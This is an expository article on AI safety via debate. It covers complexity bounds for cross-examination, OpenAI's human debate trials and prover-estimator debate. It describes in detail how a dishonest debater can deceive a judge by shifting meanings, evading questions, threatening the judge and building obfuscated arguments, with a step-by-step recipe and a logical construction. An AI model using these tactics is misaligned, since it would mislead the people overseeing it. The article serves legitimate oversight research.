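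Barnes and colleagues think the game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. They worry that this could make AI systems behave strangely or unstably in training. An honest debater with a true claim doesn't need to surprise anyone, but a system in training doesn't start out as a perfect honest debater.

### At least NEXP, and probably more

The argument so far shows that cross-examination lets a weak judge settle at least the problems in NEXP, which is a lower bound. An upper bound would show that it can't settle any problems outside NEXP. Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) compares methods of supervising AI by the hardest class of problems they can handle. It places debate with cross-examination at NEXP, but states that all the results it lists are lower bounds.

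Hubinger's standard for reaching a class is also fairly generous. A method reaches a class if the judge has a strategy under which an optimal AI system would answer every problem in the class correctly. The judge may be unable to check the answers, and trusts them only by assuming that the system is optimal.

The original proof for cross-examination is in an informal document called *Complexity theory of team games without secrets*. A reader who found it hard to follow asked online for a more formal statement of the theorem that uses only terms from complexity theory textbooks.

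The class is unlikely to be exactly NEXP, because the rules treat both debaters alike and Bob's copies can hold a long proof just as Alice's can. If the question is whether a network needs more than three colours, a valid three-colouring proves that the answer is "no". Bob can commit to the colouring, and Alice has to look for a fault in it. Debate with cross-examination can therefore decide problems in coNEXP, where "no" answers have exponentially long proofs of this kind, as well as problems in NEXP. Theorists expect the two classes to differ.

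The judge appears able to decide even harder questions if the debaters commit in turn. Alice commits to an exponentially long table, and Bob, who knows what is in it, commits to another. The debaters then argue about whether the two tables together meet some condition, using a third table that records the check. This lets the judge decide whether Alice has a table that works against every table Bob could choose. Theorists expect some questions of this form to lie outside both NEXP and coNEXP.

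Some upper bounds come from earlier work on games. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) studied games in which two players with unlimited computing power argue for "yes" and "no" before a polynomial-time judge, and asked how the games change if the players cannot see or remember everything. A player with imperfect recall may have to move with little or no information about earlier rounds. A debater whose copies answer questions is in much the same position. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) summarizes the results, which apply to games with polynomially many rounds.

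| What the players see and remember | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|
| Both see and remember every move | Exactly PSPACE |
| Both remember everything they see, but some moves are hidden from them | Exactly EXP |
| The player arguing "yes" forgets, and the other does not | Exactly NEXP |
| The player arguing "no" forgets, and the other does not | Exactly coNEXP |
| Both forget | Almost pinned down, but not exactly |

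The NEXP upper bound follows from an argument that Demaine and Heroor (2014) give in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* for team games with hidden information. In bridge, for example, partners cannot see each other's cards, much as two copies of Alice cannot see each other's questions. A team's strategy lists what each player does in every situation that the player can see. There are exponentially many situations, so the list is exponentially long. A program can guess the list and check it against everything the other side might do, all in exponential time.

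The same reasoning covers a debate in which only Alice's copies answer questions, and answer without randomness. The program guesses the whole table of their answers and tries every move Bob could make. If Bob's copies answer questions too, he also has an exponentially long table. The number of possible tables for him is doubly exponential, something like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, so the program does not have time to try them all.

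Team games with a limited number of moves are also as hard as anything in NEXP. Demaine and Hearn credit this result to Peterson and Reif in *Constraint Logic*. Demaine and Heroor explain that even one round is enough. One player picks two groups of values and shows each group to a different member of the other team. Those two players then choose their own values without consulting each other, and they win if all the values together make a given formula true. Deciding whether they can always win is one of the hardest problems in NEXP. The colouring game has the same structure, with two copies that each see one point.

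In the model of Feigenbaum and colleagues, each player privately picks a plan at random before the game starts, so a player can have a secret like Alice's random number. Barnes and colleagues rule such secrets out, so the table above does not show exactly what a judge can decide in their debates with cross-examination, especially when copies of both debaters answer questions.

### Why debate does not use random tests

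In 1991, long before AI debate, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot communicate with each other, even if the provers have agreed in advance on how to deceive the judge. In these multi-prover proofs no one points out the lie, so the judge has to find it with random tests. Testing random links in an ordinary colouring would not work, because only one link in a trillion might be bad, so the judge makes the provers rewrite their proof in an algebraic form that spreads any fault over most of the proof. In debate, the proof does not need rewriting, because an opponent who knows where the fault is can point to it. Debate therefore depends on that opponent's knowledge and honesty, whereas the multi-prover method works even if the provers share a secret random number.

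The algebraic form has its own drawback, which is that it requires an exact mathematical definition of every step in the computation. It replaces logical steps with arithmetic, so that "x and y" becomes x × y and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The arithmetic matches the logic when 1 stands for true and 0 for false, but the judge also tests the formulas with other numbers, such as x = 3.

Many questions that people might ask an AI system have no such definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a language model that drafts a law or a contract. Whether a passage is acceptable depends on human judgement, in the worst case a court's. Their formal model represents this judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes in a passage and returns 0 or 1. A person cannot judge a passage in which some letters have the value 3, so the algebraic tests do not work on computations that include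 such judgements.

A result relativizes if it stays true whenever everyone involved can consult the same black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that two of the best-known theorems about checking powerful provers do not relativize. The first, IP = PSPACE, shows that a weak judge can verify any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover. The second, the PCP theorem, shows that a judge can test a suitably rewritten proof by reading only three bits of it. The 1991 theorem about two provers also fails with some black boxes.

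The argument for cross-examination still works. A cell in Alice's table can record the oracle's verdict on a passage written out in other cells. If Bob disputes the verdict, the judge collects the passage from Alice's copies and shows it to a person. The judge then has to read the whole passage instead of six cells, but a 200-character passage takes up only about 200 cells. The rest of the protocol stays the same. For AI safety, this matters at least as much as the size of the complexity class because, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, black-box human judgement is the main feedback available for training a model to do what people want.

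### Questions that are not like proofs

Complexity classes describe how quickly problems get harder as they grow, which is only a loose guide to what people can judge. A commenter on Hubinger's list points out that he can solve a logic puzzle with fewer than ten clauses, although puzzles of that type are among the hardest in NP. He cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that counts as an easy problem in P. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results only analogies, and did not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. The step from PSPACE to NEXP is still a useful guide to design, because it corresponds to a failure people encountered in real debates, when a concept was too long to pin down in the transcript.

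The oracle is also an idealization, because it always answers a given question the same way and the theory counts that answer as correct. Irving suggests thinking of debate as a fast way to evaluate an enormous computation in which people and software, given enough time, would follow every branch of an argument. One can then ask separately whether the full computation would give a safe answer, allowing for small errors, and whether training by debate would produce the same answer. If people are systematically biased, he says, the full computation may already be wrong. The NEXP argument shows only that ideal debaters could report the computation's result faithfully.

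A commenter on *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 post, objects that the most important questions are not of this kind and are likely to be forecasts, such as whether deploying the next version of an AI system or adopting a new form of government oversight would be good or bad for the world. The commenter argues that answering them would mean simulating the world, including the AI system itself, and that no shortcut exists for anything that complex. Even if nobody lies, it is hard to see how a debate could come close to proving such a forecast.

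No one in the thread replies directly to this objection, though answers to other comments are relevant to it. According to one, judges in a debate only have to evaluate flaws that a more capable system has found, and in a recursive debate they rule on a single sub-claim. This helps with parts of a forecast that people can check, such as what happened when a similar policy was tried elsewhere. It helps less with deciding how much all the parts together should count.

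The complexity of the simulation is probably not the main obstacle. If the debaters agreed on an exact program to simulate the world, determining its output after 2ⁿ steps would be in EXP, and ideal debaters could settle it with questions to frozen copies. They would still have to argue about whether the program resembles the world closely enough, and for that question there is no table of cells to check for a fault.

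## Using people in place of copies: the OpenAI experiments of 2019 and 2020

The argument for NEXP assumes that debaters never miss a flaw. To find out how debate goes with ordinary players, OpenAI had people play every role. Irving and Askell announced in *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) that the company was starting this research and hiring social scientists for it. They planned to "replace the machine learning participants with people" and watch how the game went, according to the paper as quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI social science not just computer science is critical for AI*. Irving told Filan (2022) in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* that he hired Beth Barnes to run the experiments.

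Debate is fairly easy to try with people because it takes only two debaters and a judge. In her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes compared it with a method in which people split a task into a tree of smaller ones and no one sees the whole task. A tree of 30 tasks would need 30 people.

### Physics puzzles and a high bar

Two people who understood a physics puzzle debated it for a judge who did not. One argued honestly for the correct answer, and the other argued for a clearly worse one. The gap in knowledge between debaters and judge represented the gap between a strong AI system and its user. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide.

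The puzzles came from the book *Thinking Physics*, which contains short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. In one, the reader has to work out what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts (it stays the same). The team also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full but the judge could see only in short quotations. They settled on physics because it forces the judge to deal with unfamiliar concepts, which they thought debate would eventually have to handle.

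Suitable puzzles were hard to find. Attentive judges had to get them wrong often, while the debaters and the experimenters had to understand them well. The team rejected puzzles that one simple insight would settle. A question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, was unsuitable because videos showed clearly what the spring does but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation of why. Other questions were unsuitable because their wording left a reasonable case for the "wrong" answer, which the team noticed while inventing dishonest arguments for them.

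In each round, the team ran debates, looked for how the dishonest debater was winning, described that weakness precisely and changed the rules. If a format withstood these debates, they planned to attack it with harder questions, outside players and a bounty. They hoped to end with either rules that nobody could break or a question on which a particular dishonest strategy reliably won. Even if nobody could break the rules, they would still have been unsure whether the rules would work for debaters more skilled than any person.

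### Free text

In the early debates, the two sides took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with no other structure. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They would compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines: accuracy before seeing anything, and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer.

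The team dropped this plan partly because they doubted the judgements. Workers try to finish tasks as fast as possible, and the team worried that screening for smart ones would not solve this. They also thought judges and debaters might need to talk to each other, so they switched to better judges who could interact with the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even with very smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

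That failure led to the 90% target. In theory the honest debater has a built-in advantage, so a format that works should produce correct verdicts almost every time, and beating a baseline by a few points would not show much. A high target is also quicker to test. By the usual statistical standards, it takes nearly 400 judgements of each kind to tell 60% accuracy from 50%. But if the honest debater would win 90% of debates, the chance of losing four or more out of ten is only about 1%, so four losses in ten are enough to reject the format. A short run of wins is much weaker evidence, because a format that works only 80% of the time will still produce ten correct verdicts in a row about one time in nine.

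The transcripts showed how the dishonest debater evaded questions. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand what varying density meant, and added a new question to take control of the conversation. Judges found it hard to keep track of which questions the debaters had answered. In many debates, each side ended up repeating its most persuasive point in slightly different words.

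Barnes told Filan that closer reading would not have solved this. When two physicists discuss a problem beyond the judge's understanding and each points to a flaw in the other's argument, the judge cannot tell which flaw to look into. The debaters know which one matters, so the rules have to use their knowledge.

The dishonest debater also did well by choosing the framework for the whole problem. Misleading breakdowns of the problem like this led to the rule that both sides must build a case. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, had a related worry from competitive policy debate, where attacking and defending are known to be unequal tasks.

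Irving later decided that a silent judge had been a mistake. He told Filan in 2022 that people need to ask clarifying questions and say what they currently think, in case they have misunderstood. An honest debater would want to hear this so that it could correct a misconception before the verdict. Filan asked whether a dishonest debater could use the same information to manipulate the judge. Irving replied that he would not feel safe if his only protection were that a malicious debater understood him badly. Judges in the OpenAI trials could talk to the debaters and still went wrong, which suggests that conversation alone is not enough. But those debates used free text, so the result is weak evidence about adding conversation to a stricter format.

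### Recursion and the growth of ambiguity

The team then tried formal styles of argument, commitments in advance and several versions of recursion. Recursion dealt with the wandering, because the judge now ruled on one narrow claim. But it made the ambiguity problem much worse, because breaking off a small piece of an argument removes the surrounding text that showed what its words meant. Barnes explained to Filan that a judge who sees only one branch reads a phrase such as "the iceberg" in the way that fits that branch and has no reason to suspect a conflict with other branches.

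Barnes first thought of making debaters list in advance every claim they might want to use, then letting them make a move only by pointing to a claim on the list. But nobody could write a list that covered every direction the argument could take, against an opponent looking for a question it did not answer. She discussed the problem with Christiano, who she thinks mentioned it to Chelsea Voss. Voss had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory and suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that did not know what came later in the debate.

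### Choosing judges and fixing the question

While the rules were changing quickly, the team mostly tested them among themselves. When they returned to crowd workers, the judging was again poor, at least partly because of inattention and weak reasoning. Barnes and Christiano describe a screening test in which candidates had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one physics problem wrong. These physics problems were much easier than the ones in the debates, so anyone who missed one would probably find the debate problems hard. The test therefore selected people who reason carefully but do not know the subject, the position people would be in when judging a stronger AI system.

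The experiments did not test whether judges would stick to their instructions under pressure. Barnes told Filan that they had assumed judges would. She and Hubinger had thought about a debater that ignores the subject and tells the judge to expect horrible suffering unless it wins. She considered the example silly but thought the general problem needed work, since the other rules depend on the judge following them.

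Some of the puzzles were ambiguous, and debaters could end up arguing about what the question meant. Cross-examination doesn't help with this, because neither debater wrote the question. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question-definer, a person who gave binding answers to debaters' questions about the problem's meaning, such as whether to ignore friction. The question-definer could read other problems from the same set to see what simplifications they usually made, but did not see the debate or the answer to the puzzle. This person was also supposed to know no more physics than a judge. The need for a question-definer is mostly a side effect of using textbook puzzles, since a person with a real question can explain what it means.

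### Good-faith backtracking

The human debaters could not question frozen copies of each other, so Barnes and colleagues designed two substitutes. One of them, good-faith backtracking, returns the debate to an earlier point instead of restoring an earlier copy of the debater.

1. Alice asks Bob what he meant by something he wrote in an earlier round.
2. If Bob's answer is what she expected, the debate continues.
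3. If it surprises her, the debate goes back to that earlier round, and Bob confirms how he will answer the question from now on.
4. The two replay the debate from there, and Alice may make different moves.

Bob has now seen Alice's attack and can pick whichever meaning would defeat it, but this doesn't help him, because Alice chooses her attack again after he commits. When the players finish a debate without rewinding, each has correctly predicted the other's answer to every question they wanted to use. The outcome is then the same as if both had committed to their answers at the start.

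The method depends on cooperation, because a debater who is about to lose could keep claiming to be surprised and the debate would never end. Debaters also need to tell each other in advance, in as much detail as they can, how they would answer questions about their statements. If they often misjudged each other, they would have to rewind an impractical number of times. Barnes and colleagues thought it acceptable to rely on good faith because AI debaters would have real frozen copies, and the only difficulty was imitating those copies with people. A human trial can therefore test whether a dishonest debater loses after committing to one meaning, but not whether cross-examination would force an uncooperative debater to commit, because the rules already require debaters to commit.

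### Teams of two

The other substitute needs less trust. The debaters, Alice and Bob, each have a partner who leaves the room before the debate starts. During the debate, Alice and Bob write notes of any length explaining what they mean. Both of them can read the notes, but the judge cannot. If Alice suspects that Bob has tailored an answer to the current state of the argument, she can challenge it.

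1. Bob's partner comes in and reads the debate and the notes, but only up to the statement that Alice's question was about.
2. Bob's partner answers the same question.
3. Alice's partner reads the whole debate, with the notes, and sees both answers without knowing who gave which.
4. Alice's partner guesses which answer came from Bob's partner. If the guess is right, Alice's team wins the debate.

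If Bob settled on a meaning early and wrote it down, his partner will find it in the notes and their answers should be similar. If he has since changed his meaning, their answers should differ in a way that Alice's partner can predict. The notes are therefore Bob's only protection against losing a challenge, so he has a strong reason to keep them clear.

### Objections to the team challenge

Readers who commented on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues soon found ways to abuse these challenges. The published rules do not state what happens after a wrong guess. If a wrong guess loses the debate, any team with less than an even chance of persuading the judge does better by making a challenge, because a partner who knows nothing still guesses right half the time. For example, if the honest debater would win 95% of debates on the arguments, the dishonest debater could raise its own chance from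 5% to 50% by challenging any harmless answer. Rules with this feature could not reach the 90% target. If a wrong guess carried no penalty, the dishonest team could keep trying, and with three tries it would win seven times out of eight. The reader who raised the objection called it fatal, and said that a challenge made without good reason should have almost no chance of winning.

Differences in style add to the problem, because Alice's partner has read everything Bob wrote in the debate and may recognize his writing even when both answers mean the same thing.

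The rules could cancel a challenge when the two answers are the same, but challenges also leak information, because the challenger's partner has to read the whole debate to guess. Suppose Bob has used "the iceberg" in two senses and expects Alice to catch him. If he challenges her first, his partner reads everything and learns which sense Bob now needs. When Alice makes her challenge, Bob's partner can no longer answer like someone who stopped reading several rounds ago. Allowing only one challenge per debate would not fix this, because the dishonest team could use it on something trivial early in the debate and leave the honest team with none.

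Another reader pointed out that Bob's partner might predict where the debate was going and give the answer Bob would need. This reader preferred that Alice question Bob himself as soon as she suspects an ambiguity, and start again on another line if necessary. That amounts to asking in the open debate, which fails when a concept has more unsettled details than there is room for questions.

The most discussed fix removes the guess. Alice asks a yes/no question and names the earlier round it refers to. Bob answers it, his partner answers it from the notes up to that round, and Alice wins at once if the answers differ. Alice's partner stays out of the room and doesn't hear the exchange, so Bob can still challenge her later. A debater gains nothing from a needless challenge as long as honest partners give the same answer.

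The reader who proposed this saw that Alice could look for questions on which honest partners would disagree. She could ask something obscure and irrelevant, like whether a tree that falls with nobody listening makes a sound. If two honest partners would disagree on such questions 10% of the time, asking ten such questions would give her a 65% chance of an undeserved win. The rules would have to limit the number of questions or let someone reject irrelevant ones.

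Other readers thought yes/no questions lose too much information. A person comparing full answers can tell that "dog" and "canine" mean the same thing and can also notice when a small difference matters. One reader imagined a guessing game in which a player secretly changes the chosen word whenever the opponent gets close. Asking the player's partner to name the word from the notes forces the player to write one down, but a partner asked only whether there is a word can safely say "yes" even when there isn't one.

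Partners could also agree to answer "yes" to everything, so that their answers never differ. The readers discussed flipping the question at random, so that one partner hears "does Bob think the animal is a dog?" and the other hears "does Bob think the animal is not a dog?" This works only for questions that are easy to reverse. The proposer replied that Alice can exploit this habit by wording her question so that "yes" helps her case, but admitted that something was still odd.

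By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were describing a simpler team version. When a debater asks about an earlier statement, the other side's teammate comes in, reads the debate up to that statement and answers the question. This involves no guessing or comparing of two answers, so it avoids both the coin-flip win and the agreement to say "yes". The teammate directly takes the place of the frozen copy, and the debaters still have good reason to write clear notes.

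A teammate is a poor substitute for a copy in some ways. An honest debater can lose ground when the notes leave something out and the teammate gets wrong a question the debater would have answered correctly. A teammate who has read as far as round 4 can't go back to representing the debater at round 2. A teammate also gives only one useful answer to each question, because they will remember their first reply if asked again. Ten frozen copies that choose between two meanings at random will almost certainly produce a contradiction, but a debater and one teammate who do so will contradict each other only half the time.

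### How much the trials established

Barnes and colleagues wrote in February 2020 that cross-examination "also seems to help in practice" and had looked promising in several examples. They had not yet tested teams of two, so any practical experience they had with it probably came from backtracking or more informal play. They do not report how judges decided the iceberg debate.

Neither they nor Barnes and Christiano, writing ten months later, report how often the honest debater won with and without cross-examination, or report reaching the 90% target. The trials are good evidence that the ambiguity problem is real, because it kept appearing when people played to win. The evidence that cross-examination solves it consists of an argument, some worked cases, and the judgement of the people who designed the rules.

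Barnes told Filan in 2021 that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for the work, and that they had been fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models. In at least one debate she played both sides herself. She did count ambiguity among the problems that the team believed it had fixed by changing the rules. The problem that ended the work, which they had not fixed, was that some arguments were too tangled for either debater to find the flaw. Asked how anyone could know that rules that survived human attacks would hold for powerful AI systems, she said that strong assurance was probably out of reach. She hoped at least for principled arguments that a rule blocks a whole class of dishonest strategies.

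In August 2020, Barnes publicly asked for volunteers to play the dishonest debater in a tougher test against OpenAI's trained honest debaters. She wanted people who knew physics well, were very good at deception, and believed that some dishonest strategy should win. They had to be ruthless in the debates but cooperative in working out the rules. The questions were mostly harder ones from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, plus some puzzles about probability and statistics. Judges from Mechanical Turk had five minutes for the final round. OpenAI also offered $30 an hour to people who would train as honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. Barnes planned to start with a small pilot and, if the rules held up, recruit more attackers or offer prizes for dishonest wins. The December update contains no results from such a contest.

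Irving told Filan in 2022 that it was still early days and most of the major uncertainties about debate remained. In comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes still favoured well-trained judges who engage deeply with a debate, and a standard of very high reliability. She argued that studies looking only for a statistically significant gain over a baseline need so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed that her high standard had set the OpenAI trials apart from some later ones, and said he hoped to see more experiments with people.

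## When neither debater can find the flaw

Cross-examination stops a dishonest debater from changing what its statements mean. It does not help when the meaning stays fixed but the argument has a flaw that neither debater can find. Researchers call this kind of argument obfuscated. The honest debater can ask frozen copies about any step, get the same clear answer every time, and still not know which step to attack.

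### Warnings in February 2020

When Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination, they named flaws that neither debater can find as the next problem to work on. Under their rules, the judge assumed an argument was correct if the opponent could not show a flaw in it. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater would offer a very large argument that was slightly wrong.

They had already run into a small case of this in a debate about which of two pipes squirts water further, with Beth Barnes playing both sides. She was confident that without friction the pipes squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could cite Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure in a fluid is lower where the fluid moves faster. This seemed to give one pipe a higher pressure, which should make its water squirt further. Barnes was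 fairly sure this was wrong but could not say which step failed. The honest side could have relied on the simpler perpetual motion argument, but the judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments about unfamiliar physics, which recursion is supposed to avoid.

The write-up also has two formal versions. In one, the question is whether any string of bits passes a certain test. The honest debater has an indirect argument that such a string exists, but neither debater knows which one it is. The dishonest debater claims that no string passes, and splits this into two claims, that no string starting with 0 passes and that no string starting with 1 passes. The honest debater can only guess which claim to challenge, and has to guess again after each split. If the strings have 40 bits and only one passes, the guesses lead to it in about one debate in a trillion.

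In the other version, the debaters have to count. They can count exactly over short ranges, but over long ones they can only make estimates that are about right on average. Suppose the dishonest debater's total is too high by 8. It estimates the count for each half of the range and adds about 4 to each estimate, so the halves add up to its total. The honest debater's own estimates are too rough to show which half is wrong. After 20 halvings there are about a million short ranges, and at most a handful contain an error. If eight do, choosing a half at random each time leads to one of them about once in 131,000 debates. The prime-counting debate described earlier avoids this problem only because its theory assumes that Bob can count the primes in any range, however long.

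### How to build an argument that nobody can fault

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had concluded that this tactic was general. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could use it on every physics question they had been studying. They published argument trees for several of these questions, including the iceberg one. The only evident way to find the mistake in these trees was to check every node, because the early branches gave no clue about which side contained it.

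Irving and others had pointed out years before that the best play might be too hard to compute. The new finding was that people arguing in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose. Barnes and Christiano give roughly this recipe:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong. It should sound like something an honest debater would say.
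3. Argue that this claim is true and that it implies your answer.
4. Defend each of those two statements in the same way, and repeat.

For example, suppose a debater has to argue that a factory did not pollute a river, and both debaters know from other evidence that it did. The debater says that the chemical was in the river before the factory opened, so the factory is not the source. If the chemical was there earlier, the mistake is in the inference, because the factory could have added more. If it was not, the first statement is false. Nobody has the old records, so the honest debater doesn't know which step to challenge. Cross-examination can establish exactly which chemical, stretch of river and year the debater meant, and the frozen copies can give the same answers every time, but the honest debater still has to guess where the mistake is.

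Barnes and Christiano also give an exact version in formal logic, where "P ⇒ Q" means "if P, then Q" and is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be a false claim that the dishonest debater wants to establish. It picks three unrelated statements A, B and C, each with a 50% chance of being true. It supports F with A and A ⇒ F, and then supports each of these with two more statements:

- 1.1: B ⇒ A
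- 1.2: (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- 2.1: C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- 2.2: (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Exactly one of these four leaves is false, and which one depends on facts that neither debater knows.

| A | The other statement that matters | The false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | 1.1 |
| False | B is false | 1.2 |
| True | C is true | 2.1 |
| True | C is false | 2.2 |

The same trick works on any false statement P. Take a statement B that is true half the time. If B is true, then B ⇒ P is false and (B ⇒ P) ⇒ P is true. If B is false, the reverse holds. So exactly one of the two children is false, and it is equally likely to be either one. An honest debater who guesses at each of d levels therefore has a 1/2ᵈ chance of reaching the false leaf, which is one in four for the tree above, about one in a thousand for ten levels and about one in a million for twenty. At twenty levels, the debaters would have to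 repeat the debate some 727,000 times for an even chance of finding the flaw at least once.

### The factoring example

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has publicly found the primes, but quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. The honest debater runs such a test, reports that RSA-2048 is composite and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that the number has no prime factors. It picks a number X and claims that there are none below X and none above X, choosing X so that both claims seem equally likely to be wrong.

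The honest debater can reply only that one of the two claims must be false. If it always knew which, it could factor RSA-2048. The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a wrong step that it can't identify. Every step of the honest proof is correct, but so is almost any step the judge checks in the dishonest argument.

They do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look different. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is evidence that there is none, while failing to find a factor is very weak evidence that none exists. The judge could also learn to distrust arguments that rely on searching a huge number of cases. Barnes and Christiano expect the physics arguments to be harder to tell apart, and note that mathematicians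 have sometimes believed wrong proofs for years.

Honest arguments can also be long and fragile. When Barnes and Christiano began writing out honest argument trees for their physics questions, each tree had around 30 nodes and was less than half finished. At the end of a branch, the two sides might disagree only about whether a claim was nearly certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable. So the judge cannot simply rule against whoever offers a long argument in which every step matters.

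This finding depends largely on the researchers' own judgement. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts, Barnes said they had not done so systematically and would welcome such experiments.

### Where the argument for NEXP breaks

The proof that debate with cross-examination can decide every problem in NEXP assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power. If his computing power is limited, Alice's copies still commit her to a table of answers, and a false claim still leaves a fault in that table, but Bob may not be able to find the fault and point to it.

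In the RSA-2048 example, Alice's copies say that each smaller number above 1 does not divide RSA-2048. Bob can predict every answer, so Alice has no secret, and her copies never contradict each other. Only the answers about the two prime factors are wrong, and finding either factor means factoring RSA-2048. Repeating the questions does not help, and neither does assuming that each debater knows whatever the other knows, because neither knows the factors.

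The version with majority answers fails at the same point. Bob repeatedly picks a half of the computation that contains an incorrect step, and if he has to pick at random, his chances again halve each round. Barnes and Christiano had never expected real debaters to have unlimited power. They had hoped that AI systems would have clever internal representations of huge arguments and could unpack only the parts a judge needed to see, but they came to regard this hope as "overly optimistic".

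### Why only MA is left

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. For polynomial-time debaters, they put the limit at MA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a fast randomized checker can verify. MA lies inside PSPACE, and many theorists suspect it equals NP.

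Recursion and cross-examination do not help when an argument is too long to go through step by step, because the debaters can only sample it, and a sample will usually miss a single flaw. If the argument is short enough to go through in full, the debaters can write it out for a checker to read, so the two methods only save the judge some reading.

A reader suggested requiring both debaters to write out their full arguments in language the judge understands before the debate starts. Each could then quote contradictions or unsupported statements from the other's text. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. But writing out an argument takes time proportional to its length, so polynomial-time debaters still reach only the complexity class MA. The original hope was for a short debate about an exponentially long argument.

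"Short" here means short for the debaters. An argument of a billion steps is far too long for a person to check, but a program, such as a model trained to imitate human judgement, might be able to check it. Barnes and Christiano accepted that debate could still verify some arguments too large for unaided people, as long as they were small relative to the computation used in training.

They thought the limit mattered in practice because experts know many things they can't prove step by step to a layperson. A physicist may trust a way of setting up a problem because it has worked in hundreds of earlier problems. An argument without that shortcut could be enormous, and the physicist might be no better than anyone else at finding a mistake in it. The same problem affects amplification, a related method in which a model answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones. The equivalent of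 an obfuscated argument in amplification is a split that includes questions the model can't answer.

### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

One reader suggested that the honest debater start a debate about the argument itself, claiming that it has the structure of an obfuscated one. Barnes called this the obvious next step, but worried that the real reason for suspicion might be something like "approaching it this way feels like it will make things messy", based on experience with many physics problems. The honest debater may be unable to justify that feeling to the judge, and the dishonest debater can make the same accusation against an honest argument.

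In 2025, commenting on the newer protocol described below, Barnes suggested two ways the problem might still be manageable. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. The debaters in her trials may also have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have built sturdier honest arguments from independent lines of evidence. Second, researchers might find a protocol that distinguishes cases where the debaters would know where a flaw was from cases where they would not. For example, mathematicians can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is true, so they would notice a flaw in a long proof much sooner than one in a list of possible factors.

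### Prover-estimator debate

The main attempt to solve the problem so far is prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and Irving presented in June 2025. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to show that Bob's probabilities are wrong.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version, which works roughly as follows.

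1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice earns a small reward to the extent that Bob's probability agrees with her answer.
2. Alice breaks the current claim into a fixed number of subclaims and says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the subclaims.
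4. The system draws one combination at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what it implies for the current claim. Alice gains if this differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round. The stakes go up by a fixed factor each round.
6. In the last round, the judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

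Suppose Alice makes a false claim and supports it with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that exactly one subclaim is false, giving each a 10% chance of being the false one. These statements are consistent, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks a subclaim and says that Bob's 90% probability that it is true is too low. If this is the last round, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 of the stake because the subclaim is true, and a 10% chance of losing 0.9 because it is false. Her average gain is zero, even though Bob never found the flaw.

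### What the protocol rules out

Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. Suppose Alice's claim is true because all ten subclaims are true. Bob again says that the main claim is false and that one unknown subclaim is to blame. He is wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim. If every claim further down also depends on ten others, his error shrinks tenfold each round, while the stakes might grow only fourfold. In that case, after five rounds, Alice wins 1/100,000 of the final stake for exposing him, but he has already denied her an opening reward worth about 1/4,000 of that stake.

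The protocol therefore works only for arguments in which small errors stay small. An argument is ρ-stable if, at every step, when each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be right, ρ is 10. A majority vote can be much more stable. If 60 out of 90 studies find that a drug works, 15 of those 60, or a quarter, would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 46 studies were favourable, one flawed study would be enough to remove it.

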